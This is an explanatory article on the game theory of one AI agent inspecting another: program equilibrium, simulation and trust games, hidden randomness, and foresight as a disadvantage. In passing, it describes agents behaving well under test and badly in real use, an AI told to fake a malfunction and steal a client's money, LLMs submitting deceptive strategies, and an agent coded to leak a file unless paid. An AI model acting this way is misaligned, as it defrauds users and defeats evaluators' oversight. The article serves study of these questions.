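# One-Sided and Asymmetric Inspection Between AI Agents

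## What it means for one AI agent to inspect another

An AI agent is a program that acts on someone's behalf, for example by negotiating prices, placing orders or moving money. Because it is a program, another agent can sometimes examine it before they interact, by reading its code, sending it test questions or running a copy of it. People cannot do this to one another. Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) point out in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* that its founders and most of their successors had human players in mind.

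In a hypothetical case, a supplier's sales agent will negotiate with a customer's purchasing agent tomorrow, and the customer has a copy of the sales agent. Overnight, the purchasing agent runs the copy a thousand times with different opening offers and records the lowest price the copy accepts. Running a copy of an agent to learn what it will do is called simulation. The sales agent has no copy of the purchasing agent and will see only the messages it receives in the morning. The inspection is one-sided because only the purchasing agent (the reader) can inspect the sales agent (the readable agent).

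An agent that can read a copy of another agent gains an advantage in many interactions, but in some the copy helps both sides, and in others the reader would have done better without it. The reasons are easier to see if we start with a simple game between two agents that can read each other equally well.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) describes two programmers who each decide whether to open some private disk space to public use. Both do better if both share than if both refuse. Each does best by refusing while the other shares, and worst by sharing while the other refuses. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which sharing is cooperating and refusing is defecting. The table gives the payoffs used in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026), with agent A's payoff first in each cell.

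| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

An agent's best response is the action that gives it the highest payoff, given what the other agent does. In this game the best response is always to defect, because a defector gets 3 instead of 2 if the other agent cooperates, and 0 instead of −1 if the other agent defects. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices in which each is a best response to the other, so neither agent gains by changing its choice alone. The only Nash equilibrium in this game is mutual defection, where each agent gets 0, although both would prefer mutual cooperation, where each gets 2.

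In this game, the value of information (how much more a player expects to earn by learning the other's action before choosing its own) is zero, because the player would defect either way. Commitment, which means fixing an action or a rule in advance so that one cannot change it later, is more promising. But an unconditional commitment to cooperate only invites the other side to defect and take its 3. The useful commitment is conditional, "I cooperate if you do", and it works only if the other side can check that the rule is in place. Program code can hold such a rule, and the other side can check it by reading the code.

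### Program games and the symmetric benchmark

In a program game, each player submits a program instead of an action, and each program may receive the other's code as input before it chooses an action. The players are the people or firms that design the programs. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) separates the higher-level game among designers from the lower-level game their agents play. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs where neither designer would gain by switching programs if the other didn't.

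Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, illustrate the setting with two charitable funds managed by AI systems, each with $10,000 left to give away. Each fund values a dollar spent against global warming at 2 units, whichever fund spends it, and a dollar spent cleaning the streets of its own town at 3. Each gets 40,000 units if both give to the climate and 30,000 if both clean their streets. If only one gives to the climate, it gets 20,000 and the other gets 50,000. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so both funds clean their streets unless the two gifts can be linked.

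Tennenholtz's solution is a one-line program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both designers submit it, the texts match, both programs cooperate, and each designer earns 2. If one designer switches to any other program, the texts no longer match, so the other designer's program defects and the switcher earns at most 0. Neither designer gains by switching, so cooperation is stable even though they play the game only once. The program compares texts without running its opponent, which avoids the endless loop that would occur if each program began by running the other. Conitzer and Oesterheld trace versions of the idea back to McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988.

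Tennenholtz also proves a much more general result. A player's threat point is the most it can secure when everyone else does their worst to it, which is 0 in the game above. Any payoffs that the players can reach through some choice of (possibly randomised) actions, and that give each player at least its threat point, are the payoffs of some program equilibrium. These include rather unfair payoffs. If B always cooperates and A defects 60% of the time, A averages 2.6 and B averages 0.2, and a pair of programs can sustain this arrangement by punishing any departure from it. Mutual defection is also still an equilibrium. Equal reading therefore makes cooperation possible and stable, but it doesn't guarantee cooperation or an even division of the gains.

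The exact-copy program is also fragile. Two funds with different causes will probably run different code, and a single extra comment in one file would be enough to bring back defection. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle" and study programs that run their opponents instead. These programs treat any two opponents alike if they act alike. Other researchers build programs that search for a proof of what the opponent will do. Program games are also no longer purely theoretical. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write and submit the programs, and observed both cooperative and deceptive strategies.

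### Five things that can be unequal

In Tennenholtz's setting, the two sides are equal in every respect that matters here. Each program is able to read the other's text and receives all of it. Comparing the two files takes almost no computation. Each designer knows that the other's program will read theirs, and neither has to submit first. Any one of these equalities can fail while the others hold.

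The most obvious difference is access, since only the purchasing agent had a copy. Duclaux and colleagues describe intermediate cases in which an agent can query a deployed model without seeing its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or knows only that the two come from the same company or model family.

An agent that inspects another can learn its rule without learning its action. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors. Bob sends a robot that picks each move with probability one third, using an internal random number generator. If Alice learns only the robot's rule, she gains no advantage, because all three moves are equally likely. If she can also predict the generator, she wins every round. But if Bob himself picks at random among three robots, each of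 which can play only one move, Alice can learn the move by reading the chosen robot's rule.

Inspection may also uncover private facts, such as the highest price a buyer would pay. These facts need not be in the code, since an owner can supply them at the last minute. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* extends program equilibrium to players with private information, whose programs determine both what to disclose and how to act. An agent can also learn a private fact without reading any code, though this helps today's agents less than one might expect. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had language models bargain over groceries, and in some trials told one side the other's reservation price, meaning the worst price it would accept. In theory, the informed side should take most of the surplus, which is the gap between the two reservation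 prices. With all five models it took less than half, between 28% and 42% on average, apparently because it moved towards its uninformed opponent's demanding offers. I would expect the exact figures to change with training and stakes, since these were off-the-shelf models bargaining over goods like rice and soap. Still, the results conflict with the usual assumption in theoretical models of inspection that a reader plays a best response to whatever it learns.

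The last kind of knowledge is weak-point information, which concerns where an agent can be harmed rather than how strong it is or what it would accept. Suppose the copy of the sales agent crashes whenever a message contains a certain string of characters. The purchasing agent now has a new action, sending that string, which was not in the payoff table, though it has learned nothing about prices.

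Inspecting an agent takes money and effort, and the inspected side has some control over how much. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues note that Bob might obscure his robot's design if he and Alice are adversaries, or make it easier to understand, and even subsidise her analysis, if he wants her trust. Two agents with identical access can also learn different amounts from it. Critch and colleagues consider an agent that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect, with a proof budget that limits the length of the proofs it can search for. Its opponent is a program whose entire code is an instruction to defect. With a budget of ten characters, the agent finds no proof, because even this trivial fact takes longer than that to write down, so it cooperates and earns −1. With a budget of a billion characters, it finds the proof, defects and earns 0.

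Analysis is unequal when both agents can inspect each other but one has much more computing power or skill to draw conclusions. An agent with the ten-character budget facing one with the billion-character budget would be an example, even though each has the other's full code. The sales agent had a different problem, since no amount of computing power would have helped it study a program it did not have. Skill also matters outside code-reading. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, AI agents traded real belongings for the people they represented, and people whose agent ran on the larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, got objectively better outcomes than those whose agent ran on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

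Whether the readable agent knows about the inspection also matters. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the simulated agent either does not find out about the simulation or cannot react to it. Otherwise it could behave well in the test and badly in the real encounter. Duclaux and colleagues make the same point about black-box testing, which deters bad behaviour only if the agent cannot distinguish test inputs from real ones. They connect this to the worry that AI systems recognise when evaluators are testing them. The owner's knowledge matters too, because a supplier who knew about the stolen copy could replace the sales agent overnight.

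Finally, one side may commit first. If the reader responds to what it has read, the readable agent is the first mover, because its choice is already fixed and visible. The reader could instead try to go first. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it might publicly bind itself to copy whatever action it finds in the readable agent's code. The readable agent's designer would then earn 2 from a program that cooperates and 0 from one that defects, so the designer would choose cooperation. Without this commitment, the reader will defect whatever it finds.

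### Transparency maps

Duclaux and colleagues describe who can see what by giving each player a transparency map. Player 1's map, τ₁, takes the program that player 2 actually submitted and returns a belief, which is a probability for each program that player 2 might have submitted. Player 1's program receives this belief as input instead of player 2's code. Player 2's map, τ₂, works the same way on player 1's program.

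At one extreme, an uninformative map returns the same belief whatever program the opponent submits. At the other, an exact map puts all the probability on the program actually submitted, which is equivalent to full access to the code. If both players' maps are uninformative, the game is the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, and if both are exact, it is Tennenholtz's program game. In one-sided inspection, the reader's map is exact and the readable agent's map is uninformative.

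The framework also yields a result for that case. An undetectable deviation is a change in what a program does that leaves what its opponent observes unchanged. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if a player can always make such changes, whatever action it wants to switch to, then in every program equilibrium without randomisation that player's action is a best response to the other's action. A reader that nobody can read is in exactly this position. In the Prisoner's Dilemma its best response is to defect, so it defects, and the readable agent can then do no better than defect as well. Both earn 0. The exact-copy program needs both sides to do the checking, and taking away one side's access is enough to undo the cooperation, even though the reader still sees everything. (A reader that publicly commits first escapes this result, because the other side then does see something of its program.)

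The evidence on intermediate levels of transparency is computational. Duclaux and colleagues took eight programs for the Prisoner's Dilemma and varied transparency from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. Transparency here is the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the map removes. They also varied how cautious the programs were. At a caution level of 0.8, a program cooperates only if it assigns at least 80% probability to the opponent being one it would cooperate with under full information. With maps based on how similarly programs behave, every equilibrium at that caution level was mutual defection when transparency was 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared. They also simulated populations in which higher-scoring programs spread at the expense of the rest, and at 0.48 every population ended up in the cooperative equilibrium.

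In all of these runs, however, the two players shared one map, so whatever A could learn about B, B could learn about A. The programs also shared a proof budget, which rules out unequal analysis. The framework allows an agent with transparency 0.9 to face one with 0.2, but the experiments did not test this case, and it is hard to tell from the sharp threshold at 0.48 which of the two numbers would matter more.

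## Who gains when only one agent can read the other

In the transparency experiments, each player could learn as much about its opponent as the opponent could learn about it. Kovařík and colleagues (2023) study games where only one player can inspect the other. They take an ordinary game and give one player, the reader, one extra action. The reader can pay a cost c to learn which action the readable agent will take, then play its best response. If it doesn't pay, both players choose without seeing each other's action, as in the original game. They call the result a simulation game.

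The readable agent knows that the reader has this option and how much using it lowers the reader's payoff, but not whether the reader has used it. The reader can't use what it learns to carry out a threat, because once it knows the other agent's action, it chooses whatever gives it the highest payoff from then on, even if a reputation for harsher behaviour would have served it better. Kovařík and colleagues assume this to keep a first analysis simple, and they acknowledge that it limits where the results apply.

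A simulation game resembles what economists call a Stackelberg game, where a leader publicly commits to an action and a follower responds. The readable agent is the leader, but the follower decides privately whether to read it and uses its own resources to do so. In effect, the follower uses those resources to make the leader able to commit.

### The value of information

Whether a look is worth its price depends on how uncertain the reader is and on whether the answer would change what it does. Suppose the readable agent takes each action b with probability π(b), and let u(a, b) be the reader's payoff if it plays a against b. The value of information is

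VoI(π) = Σ_b π(b) · max_a u(a, b) − max_a Σ_b π(b) · u(a, b)

The first term is the reader's expected payoff if it learns b before choosing a. The second is its expected payoff from the best action it can choose without knowing b. The difference can't be negative, since a reader that learns b can still play the action it would have chosen otherwise. It is zero if one action is best against everything the readable agent might do.

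The reader never inspects if the value of information is below c, and always inspects if it is above c. So if a reader inspects only some of the time, it must be indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting, which means the value of information equals c.

### The trust game

Alice has $100,000 in a bank account that pays no interest, and a company called Bobble offers her an AI assistant to invest it. If the AI cooperates, the investment earns $50,000, which Alice and Bobble split evenly. But Bobble might have told the AI to fake a malfunction and take the whole $150,000. If Alice walks out, nobody gains or loses anything. The table gives the payoffs in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

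| | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| **Alice walks out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If the AI, Bobble, cooperates with probability q, trusting it earns Alice 25q − 100(1 − q) on average, which is above zero only if q is more than 80%. But if she trusts it, Bobble gets 150 by defecting and only 25 by cooperating, so it will defect. Alice expects this and walks out, so both get 0 instead of the 25 each would have had if she had trusted Bobble and it had cooperated.

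Bobble now shares enough of the AI's source code that Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to run the AI in a sandbox and find out what it will do. It isn't stable for Alice to check every time and the AI to always cooperate. If the AI always cooperates, Alice would do better to save the $7,000 and trust it blindly, but if she always trusts it blindly, Bobble will go back to stealing. In the equilibrium where she does inspect, both sides randomize between their actions.

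Bobble's payoffs determine how often Alice checks. Bobble earns 25 by cooperating, whether or not she checks. If it defects, it earns 150 when she trusts it without checking, and 0 when she checks, because she walks out. If she checks with probability p, defecting earns Bobble 150(1 − p) on average. Bobble is willing to do either only if 150(1 − p) = 25, so p = 5/6.

The AI defects at the rate d that makes Alice indifferent between trusting it blindly and checking it. In thousands of dollars, blind trust earns her 25(1 − d) − 100d. Checking earns her 25(1 − d) − 7, because she pays the programmer every time but never hands her savings to a defector. The two are equal when 100d = 7, so the AI defects 7% of the time. The value of information is then 7, the same as the price of the check. Inspection leaves Alice $16,250 better off on average than if she walked out, and Bobble $25,000 better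 off.

Alice bears all the costs of this arrangement. With a perfectly trustworthy AI she would make $25,000, $8,750 more than she gets here. About $5,830 of the difference goes to the programmer. Another $1,750 is profit she misses because the AI sometimes defects, and the remaining $1,170 or so is the average loss from theft, which happens in slightly more than 1% of cases. At these rates a check earns her no more than blind trust, so she profits from being able to inspect only because the prospect of a check keeps Bobble mostly honest.

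Inspection makes a good equilibrium possible, but Alice and Bobble can still end up in the old, bad one. If the AI defects at least 72% of the time, a check would find a cooperative AI in at most 28% of cases, so it would be worth at most 28% of $25,000, or $7,000, on average. Alice then has no reason to hire the programmer, so she walks out, and Bobble has no reason to change an AI that nobody uses.

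Kovařík and colleagues compare the trust game to Parfit's hitchhiker, a philosophical puzzle in which a driver will rescue a stranded traveller only if she predicts that he will pay her afterwards. The driver always predicts correctly and at no cost, so a traveller disposed to pay gets his ride. In the trust game, Alice's check costs money and she is tempted to skip it, so some cheating persists.

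### Why cheaper inspection need not mean more inspection

It seems natural that Alice would check more often if the programmer charged less. The next table repeats the calculation for two other prices. (The figures for other prices are this reference's own arithmetic, from the same payoffs.)

| Cost of a check | AI defects | Alice checks | Alice earns | Bobble earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5/6 of the time | 23.75 | 25 |
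| 7 | 7% | 5/6 of the time | 16.25 | 25 |
| 15 | 15% | 5/6 of the time | 6.25 | 25 |

Alice checks equally often at all three prices. Her rate of checking has to keep Bobble indifferent between honesty and theft, and the price of the programmer doesn't affect Bobble's payoffs. Bobble's rate of honesty has to keep Alice indifferent between checking and trusting, and her payoffs do depend on the price, so a cheaper check makes Bobble more honest. Alice would check more often only if theft were more tempting. If Bobble could gain 300 by defecting, for example, she would trust blindly only one time in twelve.

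Kovařík and colleagues (2023) prove a general version of this. Every simulation game has a finite number of prices, called breakpoints, where the kind of equilibrium can change. Between two breakpoints, any equilibrium can be extended to other prices by keeping the reader's strategy fixed and changing the readable agent's strategy linearly with the price. The trust game has a breakpoint at $20,000. The value of information peaks at that amount, when the AI cooperates exactly 80% of the time, so Alice never pays more than $20,000 for a check.

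The two sides therefore have different interests in the price of a check. Alice earns 25 − 1.25c, so she loses $1,250 for each extra $1,000 the programmer charges. Bobble earns 25 at any price between 0 and 20. It has a good reason to make its AI easy enough to analyse for a check to cost less than $20,000, but no such reason to make it any easier.

If checks were free, there would still be an equilibrium where the AI always defects and Alice always walks out. It is fragile because, if there were even a tiny chance that the AI would cooperate by mistake, a free check would be strictly better for Alice than walking out without one. If somebody paid Alice to check, she would always do so, and Bobble would always cooperate. But Kovařík and colleagues (2024) doubt that Bobble could arrange this in practice, since Alice would be tempted to skimp on the analysis and keep part of the subsidy.

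### Games where the only obstacle is trust

If the AI in the trust game could bind itself in public before Alice chose, it would promise to cooperate, Alice would trust it, and both would be better off. Many other games share this feature. Kovařík and colleagues (2023) consider a modified version of a game in which the readable agent first commits to a single action and the reader then responds. They call the original game a generalised trust game if every equilibrium of the modified version is strictly better for both agents than every Nash equilibrium of the original.

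They prove that if the cost of inspection is low enough, any such game has an equilibrium where the reader sometimes inspects and both sides do strictly better than in any equilibrium without inspection. The proof assumes that whenever two replies are equally good for the reader, they are also equally good for the readable agent. As in the equilibrium between Alice and Bobble, the readable agent mostly takes the action it would have committed to and occasionally deviates, while the reader randomizes between inspecting and responding as though there had been no deviation. The frequency of deviations falls towards zero as the cost of inspection does.

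The theorem proves that a better equilibrium exists, but the players might not reach it, as Alice's case shows. The theorem also assumes that inspection is perfectly reliable and that the program Alice tests is the one that will handle her money. Bobble could give her fake source code or change the code after sharing it, and a company with trade secrets might refuse to share anything. If Alice knew these failures were possible, she would have to go back to walking out, which would hurt both her and Bobble.

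### Zero-sum games

In a zero-sum game, one side gains whatever the other loses. In the unfair guess-the-number game, each player picks a whole number between 1 and N. If the numbers match, the readable agent pays the reader 1. Otherwise, the reader pays the readable agent 1.

Suppose N = 10 (the numbers in this paragraph and the next are this reference's own). Without inspection, both sides pick at random, so the reader guesses correctly one time in ten and loses 0.8 per round on average. A reader that knows the number wins 1 every round, so the value of information is 1.8. If looking reduces the reader's payoff by 0.5, the reader always looks and ends up with 0.5 per round, while the readable agent goes from winning 0.8 to losing 1.

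Now suppose that looking reduces the reader's payoff by 1.5. The reader still always looks, because it wins 1 and so loses only 0.5 overall, whereas it would lose 0.8 without looking. Being able to inspect makes the reader 0.3 better off and the readable agent 1.8 worse off, so their combined payoff falls by 1.5, the amount used up by the inspection.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that in a zero-sum game, inspection can never help the readable agent, however much payoff the reader gives up to inspect, and can never hurt the reader. The reader can ignore the option to inspect and still guarantee itself the value of the original game, so it can't end up with less. If it does inspect, it will choose the reply that is best for itself, which in a zero-sum game is the worst one for its opponent. With Alice and Bobble, by contrast, the best reply to a cooperative AI was to trust it, which was what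 Bobble wanted.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma when only one side can read

One-sided inspection doesn't help in the Prisoner's Dilemma, even though trust may seem to be the obstacle there too. In the simulation game, this follows immediately because the value of information is zero, so any money spent on inspection is wasted.

That answer assumes that the reader always best-responds to what it sees. In a program game, the reader's designer could instead submit the program that copies whatever action it finds in the other side's code. A public commitment to that program was enough to bring about cooperation.

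Cooperation fails if nobody can see the reader's program. Duclaux and colleagues' theorem on undetectable deviations rules it out when designers choose their programs without randomising. The same reasoning applies when designers do randomise, although this extension is original to this reference.

In any equilibrium, the reader always defects. If it cooperated some of the time, the reader's designer could replace it with a program that always defects. The readable agent's program would receive the same input and act as before. Wherever the reader used to cooperate, it would now get 3 instead of 2, or 0 instead of −1. The designer would gain by switching, so the original programs could not have been in equilibrium.

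The readable agent's designer can always submit a program that defects, which earns at least 0 whatever the reader does. Cooperating with a reader that defects earns −1. So the readable agent defects too, and mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome.

In the trust game, Alice could inspect Bobble's AI, and only Bobble could gain by cheating. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both sides are tempted to defect, and the side that can't be inspected has no way to prove that it will cooperate. If the readable agent had to commit to a single action first, it would defect, so the Prisoner's Dilemma isn't a generalised trust game and the theorem doesn't apply to it.

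### Seeing the odds but not the draw

So far the reader has learned the exact action the other side will take. But if the AI has a good source of random numbers, a reader of its code may learn only the odds of each action, as with the robot that played rock-paper-scissors. Kovařík and colleagues (2024) call this weaker kind of inspection mixed-strategy simulation and find that it can remove the benefit altogether.

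Suppose Bobble plans to submit an AI that always cooperates, and Alice's programmer can discover only the probability that it will cooperate. Bobble could instead submit one that cooperates 99% of the time. Alice will still trust it after reading the program, because trusting it earns her an average of 23.75, and Bobble's average rises from 25 to 26.25. The same reasoning applies to lowering the probability to 98%, then 97%, and so on.

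One might expect Bobble to stop at 85.6%, the lowest rate at which Alice gets back the $7,000 that she paid for the check. But by the time Alice knows the odds, she has already spent the money. What matters to her then is only whether trust is worth more than walking out, and this remains true down to the break-even rate of 100/125, or 80%. With an 80% program, Bobble would earn 50 on average if Alice trusted it, twice what it gets from honest cooperation. (The paper assumes that a reader who is indifferent between two replies picks the one that the other side prefers.)

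At 80%, however, Alice gains nothing by trusting Bobble, and she loses $7,000 if she checks. Bobble can't do better by choosing at random among several programs. If there is any chance that Alice will check, every program that cooperates more than 80% of the time earns Bobble less than the 80% program does, so Bobble won't use it. Alice therefore never finds a program that makes up for the cost of checking, and she stops checking. Bobble's best choice is then to defect every time, so Alice walks out and both get 0, as they did before Bobble shared any code.

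A reader could partly protect itself against this by committing in advance to reject any program with odds below, say, 95%, but the model rules out such threats. A ban on randomness would also help. If Bobble's AI had no source of random numbers and Alice knew this, its odds could only be 0% or 100%, and the game would again be the one where inspection was worth $25,000 to Bobble.

Kovařík and colleagues (2024) extend the negative result to every finite game where the readable agent sees the reader's move before it acts, provided it chooses a response that couldn't be improved for both sides at once. The trust game is one such game, because an AI that receives Alice's savings knows she has trusted it. The proof uses Bobble's strategy. The readable program can respond as aggressively as possible to every move except the one it wants the reader to make. It can then cut what the reader earns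 from that move to the minimum the reader could have secured anyway, so the reader has no extra payoff to offset what it spends on inspecting.

Reading the odds also preserves all the old equilibria, because a reader who already expects a particular program gains nothing by confirming it. Reading exact actions, however, eliminates the old equilibria if inspecting reduces the reader's payoff by a small enough amount and there is something worth learning.

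### Where partial trust, coordination or privacy restores the benefit

Bobble could reduce Alice's payoff to nothing because her only alternative to full trust was to walk out. Kovařík and colleagues (2024) give her another option, partial trust, in a trust game with slightly different payoffs. She can secretly register the business somewhere with higher taxes and safer banks, which lowers the profits but also limits how much the robot can steal. The robot, which now belongs to Bob, can't tell partial trust from full trust. Alice's payoff again comes first in each cell.

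| | Alice trusts fully | Alice trusts partially | Alice walks out |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Robot cooperates** | 20, 20 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| **Robot defects** | −100, 100 | −25, 25 | 0, 0 |

Bob is again tempted to lower the robot's rate of cooperation, but now he has to stop at about 88%. Below that, Alice's best reply changes from full trust to partial trust, which would lose Bob more than he could gain from extra cheating. A robot that cooperates 88% of the time is worth about 5.9 to Alice, so she can give up some payoff to inspect it and still benefit.

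Alice still needs a reason to inspect, so Bob must sometimes submit a bad robot. The paper describes this equilibrium, and the figures here are this report's own calculations, assuming that inspecting lowers Alice's payoff by 2. Bob submits the 88% robot 92% of the time and a robot that always defects 8% of the time. Alice inspects about 31% of the time and otherwise gives partial trust without looking. When she inspects, she gives full trust to the 88% robot and walks out on the one that always defects. Alice's average payoff is about 3.4 and Bob's is about 17.2, compared with 0 each if she walked out.

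The theorem behind this example requires the partial option to offer a better ratio of gain to risk than full trust. Here Alice risks 25 to gain 10 with the partial option, compared with risking 100 to gain 20 with full trust. Lending half as much wouldn't help, because it would halve both the gain and the risk. Bob's payoff from full trust must also be high enough that he prefers it to any lower level of trust he could exploit more heavily.

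Inspecting the odds can also help when the two sides must coordinate as well as trust each other. In another of their games, Alice and the robot must turn up for the same one of two projects before playing a trust game there. If they choose different projects, both get 0, and a player who opts out gets 1. Without inspection, both opt out. The robot will leave Alice barely better off than if she abandoned the project, so she prefers the project that gives her 10 for abandoning it to the one that gives her 9. The robot's owner prefers the other project, where the robot can cheat more before she leaves. In the equilibrium with inspection, the robot mostly goes to Alice's favourite project and sometimes to the other, so Alice has a reason to read it and learn which one to turn up for.

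Both sides do better with the weaker kind of inspection when cooperation depends on the readable agent being able to keep a secret, such as a randomly chosen password that protects its share of the profits. A reader who could predict the exact action would learn the password, so the readable agent would refuse to cooperate. A reader who sees only the odds learns that the password is random. Kovařík and colleagues combine this situation with the partial-trust game and show that inspecting the odds creates an equilibrium that is better for both agents, while inspecting the exact action doesn't.

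In rock-paper-scissors, a program that plays each move one third of the time uses randomness purely for protection. If a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, seeing the next move is worth 1 per round to a reader, but seeing only the odds is worth nothing. If the program instead played rock 40% of the time and the other two moves 30% each (this reference's own example), a reader who knew the odds could always play paper and win 0.1 per round on average. Hiding the random choice fully protects the readable agent only if knowing the odds gives the reader no advantage and the reader can't predict the random number generator.

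Hidden randomness can therefore help or hurt the agent that has it. In rock-paper-scissors it saves the readable agent from losing every round, but in the plain trust game it makes Bobble lose the whole gain from cooperation. After reading the odds, Alice would still trust a program that cheats exactly as often as she will tolerate, so Bobble has no reason to submit an honest one.

### Winners and losers

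No simple rule predicts who will gain in an arbitrary game. Kovařík and colleagues (2024) prove that when the reader sees only the odds of each action, it is NP-hard to decide whether inspection adds an equilibrium better than all the old ones, so no known method can answer the question quickly for every large game. Kovařík and colleagues (2023) have a similar result for inspection of exact actions. They also show that if inspection takes little from the reader's payoff and no two payoffs are equal, one can find every equilibrium in time proportional to the size of the payoff table.

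They also construct a game where both sides want inspection to reduce the reader's payoff by a moderate amount. The reduction must be small enough that the reader will check whether the other side has chosen a rigged game, but large enough that using the same check for theft isn't worthwhile. If there is no reduction, or if it is so large that the reader never inspects, both sides end up with nothing.

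The table shows how much each side gains or loses compared with the same game without inspection. If a game has an equilibrium in which the reader uses inspection, the table gives the results for that equilibrium. The last two rows cover games where the reader itself can lose.

| Game | What the reader sees | Reader | Readable agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, cost 7 | exact action | +16.25 | +25 |
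| Trust game, cost 7 | odds only | 0 | 0 |
| Partial-trust game, cost 2 | odds only | about +3.4 | about +17.2 |
| Guess the number from 1 to 10, cost 0.5 | exact action | +1.3 | −1.8 |
| Rock-paper-scissors, free | exact action | +1 | −1 |
| Rock-paper-scissors, free | odds only | 0 | 0 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | either | 0 | 0 |
| Some games that reward moving first | exact action | loses | gains |
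| Some games where the readable agent needs a secret | exact action | loses | loses |

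## When the ability to read is a disadvantage

An agent can end up worse off because it can read another agent, even if reading is optional and doesn't itself lower its payoff. Kovařík and colleagues show this with their "commitment game". The reader picks a row, the readable agent picks a column, and the reader's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
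| **Down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

If neither side can see the other's choice, the readable agent picks Left, which earns it 1 more than Right in either row. The reader can work this out from the payoffs alone, so it picks Down. The reader gets 2, its best possible result, and the readable agent gets 1.

Now suppose the reader will look before choosing, and the readable agent knows it. If the agent picks Left, the reader replies with Down and the agent gets 1. If it picks Right, the reader replies with Up, because 1 is better than 0, and the agent gets 2. So the agent picks Right, and the reader gets 1 instead of 2. The reader already knew what the agent would do in the original game, so it had nothing to gain from looking. But the agent gains a first-mover advantage, because it can now influence the reader's choice, which it couldn't do while its own choice was hidden.

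When looking is free, the old outcome is still an equilibrium because the reader could decline to look. If the agent expects the reader to play Down without looking, its best choice is Left. But this equilibrium is as fragile as the bad one in the trust game with free checks, and it would disappear if somebody paid the reader to look.

Suppose instead that a look lowers the reader's payoff by 0.1 (the figures in this paragraph are this reference's own). In the equilibrium that favours the readable agent, the agent picks Right 95% of the time, and the reader looks half the time and plays Up without looking the other half. The reader averages 0.95 and the agent averages 2. If a look lowered the reader's payoff by more than two thirds, the reader would never look and its payoff would return to 2. Unlike Alice, who wanted her programmer to be cheap, this reader would therefore prefer looking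 to lower its payoff by that much.

### Chicken and threats

In Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each can swerve or drive on. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) uses a version in which each driver gets 0 if both swerve and −10 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. In one equilibrium only the first driver swerves, in another only the second does, and in a third each drives on 10% of the time and averages −0.1.

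In Chicken, a driver that can see what the other is going to do will swerve whenever the other drives on, because swerving gets it −1 and crashing gets it −10. The readable driver knows this, so it drives on and gets 1. A commenter on the forum post *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner’s Dilemma* points out that the readable agent can't gain this way in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the reader defects whatever the readable agent does.

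Kovařík and colleagues note that in games like Chicken, subsidised reading can hurt the reader, help it or make no difference, depending on which equilibrium the two sides would otherwise have reached. With Clifton's payoffs it never helps, because the reader always ends up with −1, the least it gets in any of the three equilibria. Reading can help when the main danger is a failure to coordinate. Suppose two agents want to meet but prefer different places, and a meeting is worth 2 to the agent whose favourite place they choose and 1 to the other (this reference's own numbers). If both randomise, they often miss each other and get an average of two thirds each. A reader that follows the other agent to that agent's favourite place gets 1.

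A readable agent can also use the reader's foresight to make a threat. In another of this reference's own illustrations, an agent's program will leak a customer file unless the reader pays 10. The leak would cost the reader 50 and the agent 5. If the agent could reconsider after the reader refused, nobody would believe the threat, because leaking the file would only lose the agent 5. (An agent that valued the harm for its own sake might leak the file anyway.) But a reader that finds the instruction fixed in the code will pay the 10. If the reader couldn't read the code, the agent's owner would have had no reason to put the instruction there.

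### The paradox of omniscience

In *Superior Beings* (2007, first published in 1983), Brams uses game theory to study how a being with godlike powers would fare against an ordinary person. The being can foresee what the person will do. In Chicken, a person who knows this drives on, and the being has to swerve. Brams calls this the paradox of omniscience. In *Game theory and omniscience*, Jordan (2023) defines the paradox as the claim that omniscience puts a player at a disadvantage in certain games if the opponent knows about it.

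There are 78 structurally different games in which two players have two choices each and rank the four outcomes without ties. *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves* (Brams) finds the paradox in six of them. *Stabilizing Unstable Outcomes in Prediction Games* (Brams and Kilgour, 2017) explains that a game counts as paradoxical if the predictor ends up with an outcome that it ranks lower than its opponent does. The commitment game would not count, because both sides get their second-best outcome. Yet the reader would have got its best outcome had it been unable to read, so the count of six leaves out some games in which foresight harms the player who has it.

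Whether foresight hurts depends largely on how the predictor would respond to a hard line. Brams and Kilgour apply this to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, with the United States as the predictor. Analysts have often modelled the crisis as Chicken. On that view, if the Soviet Union had kept its missiles in Cuba, the United States would have preferred to stop at a blockade rather than risk nuclear war with an air strike. Soviet leaders who expected the United States to predict their choice correctly would then have kept the missiles.

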